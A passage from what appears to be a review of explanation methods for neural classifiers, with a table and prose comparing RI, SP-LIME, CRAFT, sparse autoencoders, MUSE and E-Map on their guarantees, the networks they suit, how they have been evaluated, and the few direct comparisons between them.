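| Guarantee | A limit on lost images, often too weak to be useful | 1 − 1/e of the best value for SP-LIME; weaker, conditional or none for others | None for the best set of concepts | About a fifth of the best value claimed for MUSE, with a faulty proof; none for E-Map |
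| Suitable networks | Those with a piecewise linear head, though a single linear layer leaves little to select | Any, given a measure of distance | CRAFT needs non-negative activations, as after ReLU; sparse autoencoders also work on transformers | Any classifier with few, named features |
| What researchers have measured | Coverage, agreement with the network, masking scores, one user test without a control group | Classification error, coverage, small user tests | Coherence, effect of removing concepts, stability, people's predictions | Agreement with the model, length, people's answers |

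Only a few pairs of these methods have been compared directly. RI did better than ACE on all four networks in Lam and colleagues' masking test. People did better with CRAFT than with ACE in all three prediction tasks, though neither method helped them with foxes. E-Map agreed with the classifiers more often than SP-LIME on the two medical tables. The ten students found E-Map and MUSE useful for different questions. Twelve people preferred MUSE to LIME for questions about regions, which LIME's explanations do not define.

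Lam and colleagues did not compare RI with CRAFT, sparse autoencoders, prototypes or rules, and neither did the CRAFT, MUSE and E-Map papers. The published scores cannot be compared directly because they measure different things: agreement on photographs, variance reconstructed, and answers about a table of patients. The husky-and-wolf task would be a reasonable common test for the image methods, because the explanation could be RI's covered images, a set of prototypes or a page of concepts.
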